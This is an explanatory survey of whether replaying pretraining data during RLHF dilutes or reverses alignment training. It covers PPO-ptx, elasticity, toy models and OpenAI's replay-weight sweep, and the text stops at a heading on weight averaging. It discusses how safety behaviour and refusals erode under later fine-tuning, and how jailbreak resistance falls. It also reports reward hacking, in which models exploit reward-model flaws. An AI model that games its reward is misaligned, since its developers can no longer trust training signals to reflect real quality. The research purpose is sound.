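# Whether replaying pretraining data weakens or reverses alignment training

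## What replay is and how it could weaken alignment

In language model training, replay means training on data from an earlier stage, or similar data, during or after a later stage. Developers use it because each new stage tends to erode abilities the model gained earlier. One later stage is alignment training, which uses supervised, preference or reinforcement training to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. The earlier data contains many examples of the behaviour that alignment training is meant to remove, so replaying it to restore lost abilities could also make the model toxic or unhelpful again.

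### From base model to assistant

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word or word fragment across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. This is a reasonable guess at how a web page of writing exercises would continue, but it is useless as an answer.

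The OpenAI team turned GPT-3 into an assistant in three steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained it on demonstrations, which were answers people had written to about 13,000 prompts. Next, people ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings by giving each answer a score. In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant generated answers and training shifted it toward the ones that scored well. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how recipes have grown since then, with some developers by 2026 training several specialist models with reinforcement learning and then merging their skills into one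 final model. Developers may choose to replay earlier data at any boundary between stages.

Alignment training can reduce a model's general ability, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, raised the concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. Ouyang and colleagues then observed the tax on public tests, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, treat it as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the long-known tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) notes that language models rarely forget all their pretrained knowledge, though their performance often drops.

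The KL penalty already restrains the model, but only on the answers it generates to prompts in the RLHF set. Pretraining replay instead trains the model to keep predicting ordinary documents well. Lambert therefore presents the two as separate tools, and OpenAI's PPO-ptx, which adds a pretraining loss to RLHF, uses both.

### Reasons to expect harm, and reasons to doubt it

Pretraining text includes insults, false claims and questions that nobody answers, and training on such text makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Ouyang and colleagues warned that their pretraining mix might make some undesirable behaviours more likely if the pretraining data contains them, and suggested filtering toxic text out of the mix.

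Replay might also weaken alignment because of what *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls elasticity. Aligned models tend to return quickly toward the pretraining distribution when fine-tuned against their alignment, for example on unsafe answers after safe ones. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to pretraining corpora being so much larger than alignment datasets that they influence behaviour far more. More pretraining text might therefore move an aligned model further toward its pretraining distribution, but this is an inference. This return follows training on data that contradicts the alignment, and most web text, such as a page about bridges, does not contradict it.

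Replay may instead interfere little with alignment training, because a model can behave one way on web pages and another way in conversations, which carry formatting that web pages lack. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) makes a related point about replay that penalises departures from the original model's predictions. The penalty acts directly only on the replayed passages and affects other contexts only through shared parameters. On this view, replaying web text mostly preserves how the model handles web text, and may do little to harm or protect the assistant's behaviour.

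### Three arrangements

Much of the disagreement about replay arises because people use the word for procedures that differ in when the model is trained on general data and when it is trained on alignment data.

In mixed replay, pretraining and alignment data appear in the same stage, as in PPO-ptx. A developer can set the strength of replay with a replay weight, γ, which multiplies the pretraining loss before it is added to the alignment objective. The alternative is a replay fraction, ρ, the share of training steps or examples that consists of replayed data. Kotha and Liang (2026) use the fraction in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, and note that a stage then needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps to keep the same amount of new data. At ρ = 0.5, the stage doubles in length. A developer who keeps the length fixed instead must drop half of the alignment examples, and the aligned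 behaviour may then be weaker because the model had less alignment training, whatever the replayed text contained.

Replay can also be a separate stage after alignment training, in which case the aligned behaviour has to persist through a period with no examples reinforcing it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compares this arrangement with mixing in replay data from the start, and in its experiments the timing affects whether the trained behaviour persists. A customer's later fine-tuning closely resembles this separate stage, even when the customer doesn't intend it as replay. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests models after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, because earlier work had found that such training can damage safety guardrails.

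With early alignment data, the developer does the reverse of replay and places material about good behaviour in pretraining, or in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives the usual motive, that safety training confined to the later stages may stay shallow and fragile. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added synthetic documents about AI systems acting well in high-stakes situations, at about 1% of the pretraining text. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses structured examples that combine safety with general reasoning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, train on documents rather than conversations and mix them one to one with ordinary pretraining data. That mixture contains replay, but the model has not yet had any assistant training for the replay to undo,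 so a good result there is weak evidence about adding web text to RLHF.

### Three kinds of content

The content of the replayed data matters as much as the timing. The original worry concerns raw pretraining text, such as web pages, books and code with no chat format. This text is often hard to obtain because many developers do not release their pretraining data. Kotha and Liang draw fresh samples from the old distribution instead of reusing the exact documents, and where the original data is not public, they substitute a public collection that resembles it. Even a developer with full access can replay only a small fraction of the pretraining data. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining data as they had RLHF data, and estimated that such a subset covers around 0.01% of the corpus.

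General conversations pair everyday instructions, or questions about mathematics and code, with an assistant's answers. They demonstrate much of what alignment training teaches, including answering the question, so replaying them trains some of the aligned behavior again along with the general skills. The author of the answers can also vary. Shi et al. and de la Fuente and Conmy both have the model itself write them before the new training begins, which keeps the replayed text close to what the model would produce.

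Safety examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and often include similar-looking harmless requests with proper answers. Replaying these examples repeats the alignment training directly, so it would be no surprise if doing so preserved refusals. That result would not show what effect replaying web text has.

Real training mixtures blur these categories. Tice and colleagues' supervised stage used 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, along with multiple-choice questions from midtraining reformatted as chats. If a model still refuses harmful requests after training on such a mixture, the safety examples may be the reason, so the result cannot show that the rest of the mixture was harmless.

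### Dilution and reversal

Replay could weaken alignment to very different degrees. In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 0.30 on a toxicity test, where lower is better, and alignment training alone lowers the score to 0.10. The developer then repeats the alignment training with replay.

If the new score is 0.15, replay has diluted the alignment. The model is still much less toxic than the base model, but it has lost 0.05 of a 0.20 improvement, or a quarter. A score of 0.30 would be reversal, because the whole improvement would be gone. A score of 0.35 would also be reversal, because the model would be more toxic than the base model. A score of 0.10 would mean that replay left the behaviour intact, and 0.07 would mean that it strengthened the alignment.

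Telling these outcomes apart requires comparing three models: the base model, the model with alignment training alone, and the model with alignment training plus replay. Without the model that had alignment training alone, researchers would see toxicity fall from 0.30 to 0.15 and could easily miss the dilution. If they lacked the base model instead, they would see toxicity rise from 0.10 to 0.15 but could not tell how close that is to reversal. The word "base" can mislead, because some papers use it for whatever model they start from. For example, de la Fuente and Conmy use it for a Qwen model that already follows instructions.

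### What studies measure

The easiest measure to compute is the reward score, the reward model's average rating of the answers. It tracks what RLHF optimises, but the reward model only approximates human judgement. The one that Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted the preferences of the labelers who supplied its training data about 72% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studies how, beyond some point, pushing the score higher can make the answers worse by the standard that the score is meant to represent. A small fall in reward under replay could therefore mean that the answers got worse, or that they exploit the reward model's mistakes less.

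Reward also measures behavior only on the kind of prompt used to compute it. OpenAI's reward model scored replies to customer requests, whereas RealToxicityPrompts, a common toxicity test, gives the model the opening of a passage to continue. Replaying web text could make continuations of unformatted text more toxic without changing the replies to customers, so reward would stay the same.

Human preference, the rate at which people choose one model's answer over another's, does not rely on a reward model, but it depends on who is judging and how carefully. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the labelers had to guess what the customer who wrote each prompt had wanted. Askell and colleagues found that contractors barely distinguished a model of 13 billion parameters from one of 52 billion, which they attributed to the contractors'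 limited training and incentive to finish quickly. Raters who miss a gap that large could also miss mild dilution.

Toxicity tests usually rely on an automatic classifier. Askell and colleagues list known faults, including low agreement between the people who label toxic text and biased labels for some minorities. A model can also score well by writing very little. In the OpenAI study, the supervised model was the least toxic, but its continuations also fitted their prompts worst, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was producing very short or degenerate text.

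To measure truthfulness, many studies use TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, or count the facts a model makes up when it should work only from a supplied document. Neither fully measures honesty, because researchers cannot directly read what a model "believes" and compare it with the answer. A model can also be truthful by declining to answer, so a good study also reports how informative the answers are. TruthfulQA scores are sensitive to prompting. Askell and colleagues found that showing a model some TruthfulQA examples raised its score far more than their general prompt about being helpful and honest.

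Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Some studies report similar measures. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, for example, uses the refusal rate on HarmBench and the harmfulness score from StrongREJECT. All such figures depend on the list of requests and on how hard the testers try to get around the refusals. A model that refuses everything, or that can no longer write a coherent answer, has an attack success rate of zero. Researchers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists refusals among the failures that over-optimisation can produce. If replay makes a model more compliant with all requests, over-refusal falls while attack success rises, so reporting only one of the two is misleading. A model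 can also pass over-refusal tests and still answer everyday questions badly.

The form of a test can also hide a change. After Shi and colleagues fine-tuned assistants on new facts, scores barely changed on a multiple-choice test scored from the probabilities of the answer options, but fell by 35 points on average on tests that required a written answer. Baines and colleagues found a similar gap between what two of their models said and what they did. The models endorsed the same rulebook about equally often in conversation, but when they had to choose between following it and making more money, one usually followed it and the other usually chose the money.

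## Theory: when replay and alignment training compete

### The PPO-ptx objective

PPO-ptx combines alignment and replay in a single quantity that the model learns to maximise. In slightly simplified notation, Ouyang and colleagues write it as

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the supervised fine-tuned model it started from, and E is an average. The left average is over prompts x from the RLHF set and the current model's answers y, and the right average is over passages z of pretraining text.

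The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer. The KL term compares the probabilities the two models give that answer. If π gives it ten times the probability that π₀ does, the log of the ratio is about 2.3, so the term lowers the objective by about 2.3β. The pretraining term is the log-likelihood of the passage, or the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments), each given the tokens before it. Pretraining maximises this same quantity. Setting γ to zero removes the pretraining term and leaves ordinary RLHF.

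The KL term covers only the model's own answers, so it can miss damage elsewhere. Suppose RLHF made the model worse at continuing a French newspaper article, and no prompt called for anything similar. The KL term would not change, but the pretraining term would fall as soon as the replayed sample included French news. However, the pretraining term does not directly limit how the answers to customers change.

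Many developers no longer use the full objective. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert names GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models among recent recipes without a KL penalty. He also lists the pretraining term among tools that mostly stabilise one setup and are dropped in the next generation of models. If a developer kept replay but dropped the KL penalty, the balance between reward and pretraining text would depend only on γ.

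### Where the two goals conflict

The model predicts each token from its context, the text that comes before that token. In RLHF the context is a prompt plus the part of the answer the model has already written, while in replay it is the beginning of a document. The two training goals conflict directly only in contexts that occur in both kinds of data and for which the goals favour different continuations. In all other contexts, a sufficiently flexible model could satisfy both goals completely.

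Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for supervised training. In their setting a developer fine-tunes a model on some task and adds safety examples with weight λ. They show that the loss on the task can exceed its minimum by at most

λ × Σ (frequency of the context in the safety data) × (KL divergence between the two datasets' answers)

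where the sum covers only contexts that appear in both datasets. The proof compares the trained model with an imaginary one that follows the task data wherever the task data applies and the safety data everywhere else. The imaginary model departs from the safety data only in shared contexts. Because the trained model is the optimum, its total loss cannot be higher than the imaginary model's, and the bound follows.

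The same algebra works if alignment data replaces the task and pretraining text replaces the safety examples. The harm to alignment is then at most γ times the disagreement in shared contexts, and zero if no contexts are shared. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues did not study pretraining replay. RLHF also differs from this setup because it optimizes a reward rather than fitting a fixed set of answers. The result also assumes that the model can represent the combined behaviour exactly. Even then, the bound is useless if web text sometimes continues a context in a way that the alignment data never does, because the KL divergence is then infinite.

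Chen and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2-7B. They first trained it on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and then fine-tuned it on other datasets while replaying Orca as the "safety" data. Task performance suffered least with code edits, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's, and more with Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's. This fits the theorem, but code edits differ from Alpaca in many ways besides their similarity to Orca. And because the experiment measured prediction loss on general instructions, it is weak evidence about refusals.

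The amount of overlap in practice depends on the prompt format. OpenAI's customers typed free text, and some prompts gave only the start of a story or a few examples of a pattern for the model to continue. A web page could easily begin the same way. The chat formatting used with later models should make exact overlap with web pages rarer.

Overlap also depends on which text goes into the pretraining term. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) computed the "ptx" term on the supervised fine-tuning set because the original pretraining data was unavailable. The fine-tuning examples have the same form as the RLHF prompts, so the overlap is large, but their answers mostly agree with the answers that earn high reward. A pipeline like this can therefore produce good alignment results with a "ptx" loss without testing web text.

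### An illustration with one shared context

A toy calculation shows how the conflict could play out where contexts do overlap. The numbers are invented. One context occurs both in the RLHF prompts and in the pretraining text, and the pretraining text continues it harmfully 20% of the time. The trained model continues it harmfully with probability p. A harmless continuation earns a reward of R and a harmful one earns nothing. Without the KL term, the model maximises

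R(1 − p) + γ[0.2 ln p + 0.8 ln(1 − p)]

If γ is zero, the best p is zero. If R is zero, the best p is 20%, the rate in the text. In between, setting the derivative to zero gives

R/γ = 0.2/p − 0.8/(1 − p)

so the harmful rate depends only on the size of the reward relative to the replay weight. The table below also gives the rate that would result from replacing replay with a KL penalty of weight β, toward a reference model that is harmful 20% of the time.

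| R/γ or R/β | Harmful rate with replay | Harmful rate with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 18.4% |

If the base model also had a harmful rate of 20%, the model would keep about nine tenths of the improvement from alignment training with replay at R/γ = 10. It would lose about half at a ratio of 1 and nearly all at 0.1. In this example, replay can move the harmful rate back toward the base model's 20% but cannot raise it above that, unless the replayed text is more harmful than the base model was.

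The two columns nearly match when the reward is weak but differ enormously when it is strong, because ln p falls without limit as p approaches zero. If a harmful continuation appears in the replayed text, a model that assigns it almost no probability incurs a very large loss. The KL penalty instead weights each continuation by how often the trained model produces it, so continuations that have become rare contribute little. Lambert describes the same contrast, calling training on fixed data mass-covering and KL-penalised reinforcement learning mode-seeking. In a shared context, replay therefore tends to leave a little of the old behaviour. Raising R/γ from 10 to 100 reduces the harmful rate only from 1.8% to about 0.2%.

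Shared contexts may also be much more common in one dataset than in the other. If this context made up 1% of the contexts in RLHF but only 0.01% of those in the replayed text, the effective ratio would be 100 times R/γ. At a nominal ratio of 1, the harmful rate would then be about 0.2% instead of 10.6%. The toy case does not show where a real training run falls, so measurements such as OpenAI's sweep of γ matter.

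*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) represents old and new behaviour as two bell curves, with the trained model giving some share of its probability to each. In supervised training, using only new data drives the old behaviour's share to zero. If a fraction λ of the data is old, the old behaviour's share is exactly λ. In the toy context, a mixture of 10% pretraining text and 90% harmless answers would give a harmful rate of 10% × 20%, or 2%.

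They also prove that replay leaves the objective unchanged in a form of reinforcement learning, but the proof does not cover PPO-ptx, which is a form of RLHF with replay. In their setup, the target already includes a chosen share of the old behaviour, and the trainer reweights the replayed samples so that the average update stays the same. Replay there only prevents the old behaviour from disappearing from small batches by chance. PPO-ptx adds a separate loss without this reweighting, which shifts the optimum, as the toy case shows.

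### Shared parameters and limited capacity

Replay can also affect conversations that share no contexts with it, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how one supervised update changes the probability that a model gives aligned answers. The change depends on how similar the gradients (the directions in which examples shift the parameters) are in the training and tested contexts. If a page about bridges and a request for a weapon have nearly unrelated gradients, training on the page barely changes the answer to the request.

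Huang and colleagues split the effect of an update into two parts. The "driving force" comes from the content of the training data and is positive when the data resembles aligned answers more than misaligned ones. The "rebound force" comes from the model's existing behavior. A supervised update raises the probability of the token in the data and lowers the probability of the tokens the model would otherwise have predicted. In a well-aligned model, those are mostly tokens from aligned answers, so data unrelated to safety can still erode alignment to the extent that the gradients are similar.

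The same formula suggests that replay has little effect when the model's predictions already match the replayed text, because the update then averages out to zero. An aligned model that still predicts web pages about as well as the base model did should therefore change little when it trains on them. If alignment training has shifted those predictions a lot, replay would push them back further, and some of that correction could also affect how the model behaves in conversations. This is an inference from a theory that Huang and colleagues developed for supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they did not measure the two forces directly in large models.

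Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that the loss applied to replayed text matters too. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Because the model's pretraining data is not public, they replayed text from another model's corpus. Training the model to predict that text made forgetting on knowledge and science tests worse than using no replay. A KL penalty that kept its predictions on the same text close to their original values almost eliminated the forgetting. Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token training made the model learn the substitute corpus as a new distribution, whereas the KL penalty only penalized changes in its predictions. They did not test refusals or toxicity, so harm to alignment is possible but untested.

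The two goals can also compete for limited capacity, even without any overlap. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models with 6 million parameters mainly on English and then taught them Spanish, with a KL penalty on text the models had generated themselves. A model that had seen only 20 tokens per parameter in pretraining learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter had little capacity left, so every gain in Spanish made its English somewhat worse. In further experiments, larger models with the same pretraining loss forgot less.

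Replay could therefore crowd out alignment in a small model with very long pretraining, since preserving old text and learning new behaviour would both need the same limited storage. Some commercial models come close to this. Marek and colleagues note that developers train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter so that they are cheap to use. But the conflict is probably weaker for alignment than it was for Spanish, because learning a second language requires storing far more information than learning to refuse certain requests.

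### Elasticity

The elasticity argument in *Language Models Resist Alignment* gives a more general reason to worry about pretraining data. The paper calls a model elastic if a dataset much smaller than the one that changed it can return it close to its earlier state.

The argument treats a language model as a data compressor. If the model gives a token probability q, the compressor can store that token in −log₂ q bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length, so a model that predicts a dataset well has a low rate on it. Lowering the rate is equivalent to lowering the usual training loss.

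The theorem concerns three datasets: D₁, the large pretraining set; D₂, the much smaller alignment set; and D₃, an even smaller perturbation. As D₃ grows, the model's normalised compression rate changes faster on the alignment data than on the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to |D₁|/|D₂|. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, the rate on the alignment data changes on the order of 10,000 times as fast. The team compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

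The theorem is less secure than the comparison suggests. It assumes that the probabilities in all three datasets follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, which the team lists as its main theoretical limitation. The paper's sign convention is also inconsistent. It defines the normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value means better compression, but then describes a higher value as worse. The theorem therefore supports the claim about relative sizes better than the claim that both datasets lose. The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning happens after alignment.

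The experiments do test training in sequence. To look for "resistance", the team fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three equal portions of a dataset and saved a checkpoint after each portion. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones, and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across general instructions, truthful answers and safe answers. The gap was sometimes large, such as 0.167 against 0.235 for Llama2-7B on general instructions, and sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on truthful answers. Lower loss is only indirect evidence of a pull toward pretraining, because the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict.

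The "rebound" experiments are closer to the practical worry. The team trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (either favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started out better but declined faster at first, then more slowly. The initial decline was also steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining data (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

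### What elasticity implies for replay

In these experiments, the second-stage examples answered the same kinds of prompt as the first-stage examples but in the opposite way, so the two sets overlapped almost completely and disagreed as strongly as possible. By the overlap argument, this is the worst case, and most web text is far from it. The experiments therefore do not show that replaying web text causes the same fall.

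The theorem also doesn't settle whether replay weakens alignment training, because it focuses on dataset size. Lin and colleagues replayed about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus, and adding that much text would increase the ratio |D₁|/|D₂| by only about 0.01%. If replay has a noticeable effect, the more likely cause is that the model sees the text during or after alignment training, and the theorem doesn't account for timing.

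Later work supports the rebound but complicates the explanation. Huang and colleagues reproduced it with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, training each model on 8,192 examples of safe answers and then 8,192 of unsafe ones. Safety quickly returned to its starting level, however long the safe training had lasted. Models first trained on harmful or incorrect advice also lost most of their misalignment after a few steps of training on good advice. The rebound can therefore remove bad behaviour as well as good.

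The return to the base model's behaviour was incomplete. Huang and colleagues took Gemma-2-2B checkpoints whose measured safety had fallen back to the base model's level and tested how well they predicted the original safe answers. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 for the base model, −1.15 after 128 steps of safe training followed by reversal, and −1.04 after 1,024 steps followed by reversal. The models thus kept a trace of their alignment training, and it was stronger after longer safe training. They also relearned safe behaviour faster. A pull toward pretraining does not by itself explain why the earlier training still had an effect. The result is mildly encouraging for mixed replay, because alignment examples recur throughout the stage and could quickly restore safe behaviour that the replayed text weakens.

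Huang and colleagues also tested a case closer to replay, in which the second-stage data did not contradict the safe answers. After safety training, they fine-tuned models on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. Models that had learned a single fixed refusal sentence lost safety faster than models that had learned varied refusals, even when both started at the same safety level. Narrow alignment may therefore be more vulnerable to later general data. However, Alpaca consists of requests followed by answers, so it may teach compliance directly in a way that a web page would not.

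The examples within a harmless dataset also differ in how much damage they do. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, researchers fine-tuned aligned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. Randomly chosen examples raised the attack success rate of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.1% to 12.7%. The examples that produced the largest gradients raised it to 18.4%, and those with middling gradients to only 5.8%. The large-gradient examples also left the model's predictions closer to those of its pretrained version, as elasticity would predict. Many of them were tasks with short answers, unlike the long answers the model usually gives. The evidence that their gradients pointed back toward the pretrained parameters was weaker, because the differences were small and appeared only in the final layer. If the size of the mismatch is what matters, the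 risk from replay depends more on how badly the aligned model predicts the replayed text than on the fact that the text comes from pretraining.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) continued training several aligned models on educational chemistry material rather than on instructions that contradict alignment. Every model then scored worse on value tests and became less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Models with aligned material in pretraining from the very start kept their lead on the value tests, which fits the idea that models return toward whatever pretraining contained, but they also lost resistance to jailbreaks. Replaying 5% safety data restored both measures. The chemistry material was new specialist training rather than a sample of the original pretraining text, so the models had more to learn from it than they would from ordinary replay.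 Even so, the result is evidence against relying on low overlap alone, because chemistry is far from most safety prompts and training on it without alignment examples still weakened aligned behaviour.

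## Sweeps of the replay weight: reward and human preference

In theory, the harm from replay depends on how large the reward is relative to γ, and on how often web text and users' prompts share contexts. Both are hard to calculate for a real model, so researchers instead run a sweep, training the same model several times with different amounts of replay and comparing the results. The most direct sweep for this question is one that OpenAI ran on GPT-3 models in 2022.

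### OpenAI's sweep of γ

RLHF without replay had lowered the scores of OpenAI's models on SQuADv2 and DROP, two tests of reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model at a range of values of the replay weight, γ. They tracked the two test scores, the average reward on a validation set of prompts, and human labelers' ratings of answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

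The model regained what it had lost on both tests when γ was 20 or more. The reward fell as γ rose, though Ouyang and colleagues describe the drop as minimal when γ is well chosen. Human ratings hardly changed with γ. OpenAI chose 27.8 for every model size, up to 175 billion parameters.

A replay weight of 27.8 does not by itself show whether replay or reward had more influence on the training, because reward and log-likelihood have different units. Still, so large a weight is hard to reconcile with heavy overlap between the two kinds of data. In the toy calculation with one shared context, a reward of 1 and a γ of 27.8 would remove nearly all of the alignment, but OpenAI's labelers saw nothing like that. The pretraining text and the customers' prompts probably seldom required different continuations of the same context, although the result could also reflect how OpenAI's code scaled the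 two losses.

Labelers also compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. Adding the pretraining mix did not change their preferences much. Alignment training itself had a far larger effect, with labelers preferring the largest PPO-ptx model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. At the larger sizes, PPO-ptx did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 rather than for an instruction-following model. Such prompts often read like the start of a document, so dilution should appear there first if the overlap argument is right, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence of it.

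Every reinforcement learning run, including those with γ at zero, started from a supervised model whose training data was 10% pretraining text, so OpenAI's preference results don't compare replay with no replay at all. OpenAI also tried starting models trained with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining text. The 10% version stood out in human ratings, but the choice seemed to matter little after reinforcement learning.

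The ratings also mostly measure helpfulness. At the time, OpenAI trained its models to put helpfulness to the user first, even for requests that could cause harm, and the labelers saw too few violent, sexual or otherwise harmful answers to compare models on them. Flat ratings are therefore good evidence that replay did not reduce ordinary helpfulness, but almost no evidence about refusals. The results of OpenAI's separate toxicity and truthfulness tests were less favourable to replay.

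### How much ability replay restored

The benefit depended on the test. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. "Few-shot" prompts included some worked examples, and "zero-shot" prompts included none.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without the pretraining term | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
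| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Replay fully restored few-shot performance on SQuADv2 but recovered only about a seventh of the zero-shot performance lost on DROP. When OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model with replay for twice as long, its scores on both tests started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below.

Besides the weight, a developer has to choose how much text to replay. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, so replayed text made up 89% of the examples, and this doubled the training time. With γ held constant and only four examples per episode, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text during training. With 32, human ratings were better in preliminary runs, but training took several times as long. More text at the same γ makes the replay gradient less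 noisy but not stronger, so these runs didn't test stronger replay. They do suggest that replaying too little text can lower human ratings somewhat, which a developer could mistake for a conflict between replay and alignment.

Replay also made the results depend less on the learning rate. Without it, every run on the two smaller models with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged, meaning training broke down.

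### A stronger KL penalty as the alternative

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace replay in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, as it should if replay works only by limiting how far training moves the model. They set the replay weight γ to zero, used GPT-3 as the reference model, and raised the penalty's coefficient as far as 2.0, 100 times the default. The reward dropped significantly, yet the model never fully regained its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. Using the supervised model as the reference gave similar results.

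On reading comprehension, at least, replay recovered more ability than the KL penalty did, with a smaller loss of reward. One likely reason is that the KL penalty acts on the same answers that earn the reward, so a strong penalty directly limits the alignment gain.

### Why a lower reward may not mean worse answers

OpenAI trained its reward model so that the difference between two answers' rewards estimates the log-odds that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring one. If replay lowers the reward by d, labelers should choose the replay model's answer with probability 1/(1 + eᵈ). With a drop of 1, they would choose it 27% of the time, an easily noticed difference. With a drop of 0.1, they would choose it 47.5% of the time, and a 95% confidence interval would need about 1,500 comparisons to exclude an even split. OpenAI's published intervals are several percentage points wide, so a small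 drop in reward can correspond to a real loss of quality that the human ratings were too imprecise to detect.

The drop in reward may also involve no loss in human preference, since OpenAI's human ratings did not simply follow the reward. With replay on, labelers gave poor ratings both to models trained with a KL coefficient of 2 and to models trained with a coefficient of zero, which had no KL penalty to limit optimization for reward. The best ratings came at 0.01 to 0.02. Some limit on reward optimization evidently improves the answers, and replay might provide part of that limit.

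More recent work supports this. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model, was more frequent and severe at higher reward scores. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), researchers ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models and found that, beyond moderate accuracy, a more accurate reward model hardly improved the resulting assistant.

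Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report an extreme case in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. While aligning a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, they tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In one run, the reward measured during training reached a perfect margin between the good and bad answers, but the model's generated text did not change at all.

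Even so, a developer can't assume that a fall in reward is harmless. To find out, they need to have people judge answers from models trained with and without replay, including answers to the kinds of request on which alignment might fail.

### How to read a reward-against-ability curve

Later studies usually plot reward against ability, with one point for each trained model. Suppose model A has a reward of 1.0 and scores 50 on a reading test, B has 0.9 and 60, and C has 0.8 and 55. Model C is worse than B on both measures, so a developer has no reason to choose it. Choosing between A and B depends on how much reward the developer will give up for ability. The models that no other model beats on both measures, here A and B, form the Pareto front.

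To compare replay with another method, researchers sweep the settings of each and plot its front, the best trade-offs it achieves between reward and retained ability. At any given reward, the better method retains more ability. Comparing a single run of each can mislead, because one method may have been applied more strongly than the other. If the fronts cross, the better method depends on how much reward the developer wants.

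How researchers draw the front also affects what it shows. In *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting in reinforcement learning, researchers trained models under many settings, kept those within two accuracy points of the front, and fitted a smooth curve to them. Such a curve shows what a method can do when well tuned, which may be better than a developer's first attempt. Some plots also replace ability with something easier to measure. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) plots reward against KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved but not which abilities it has lost.

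To separate dilution from reversal, the plot also needs a point for the model before alignment training.

### Replay against weight averaging

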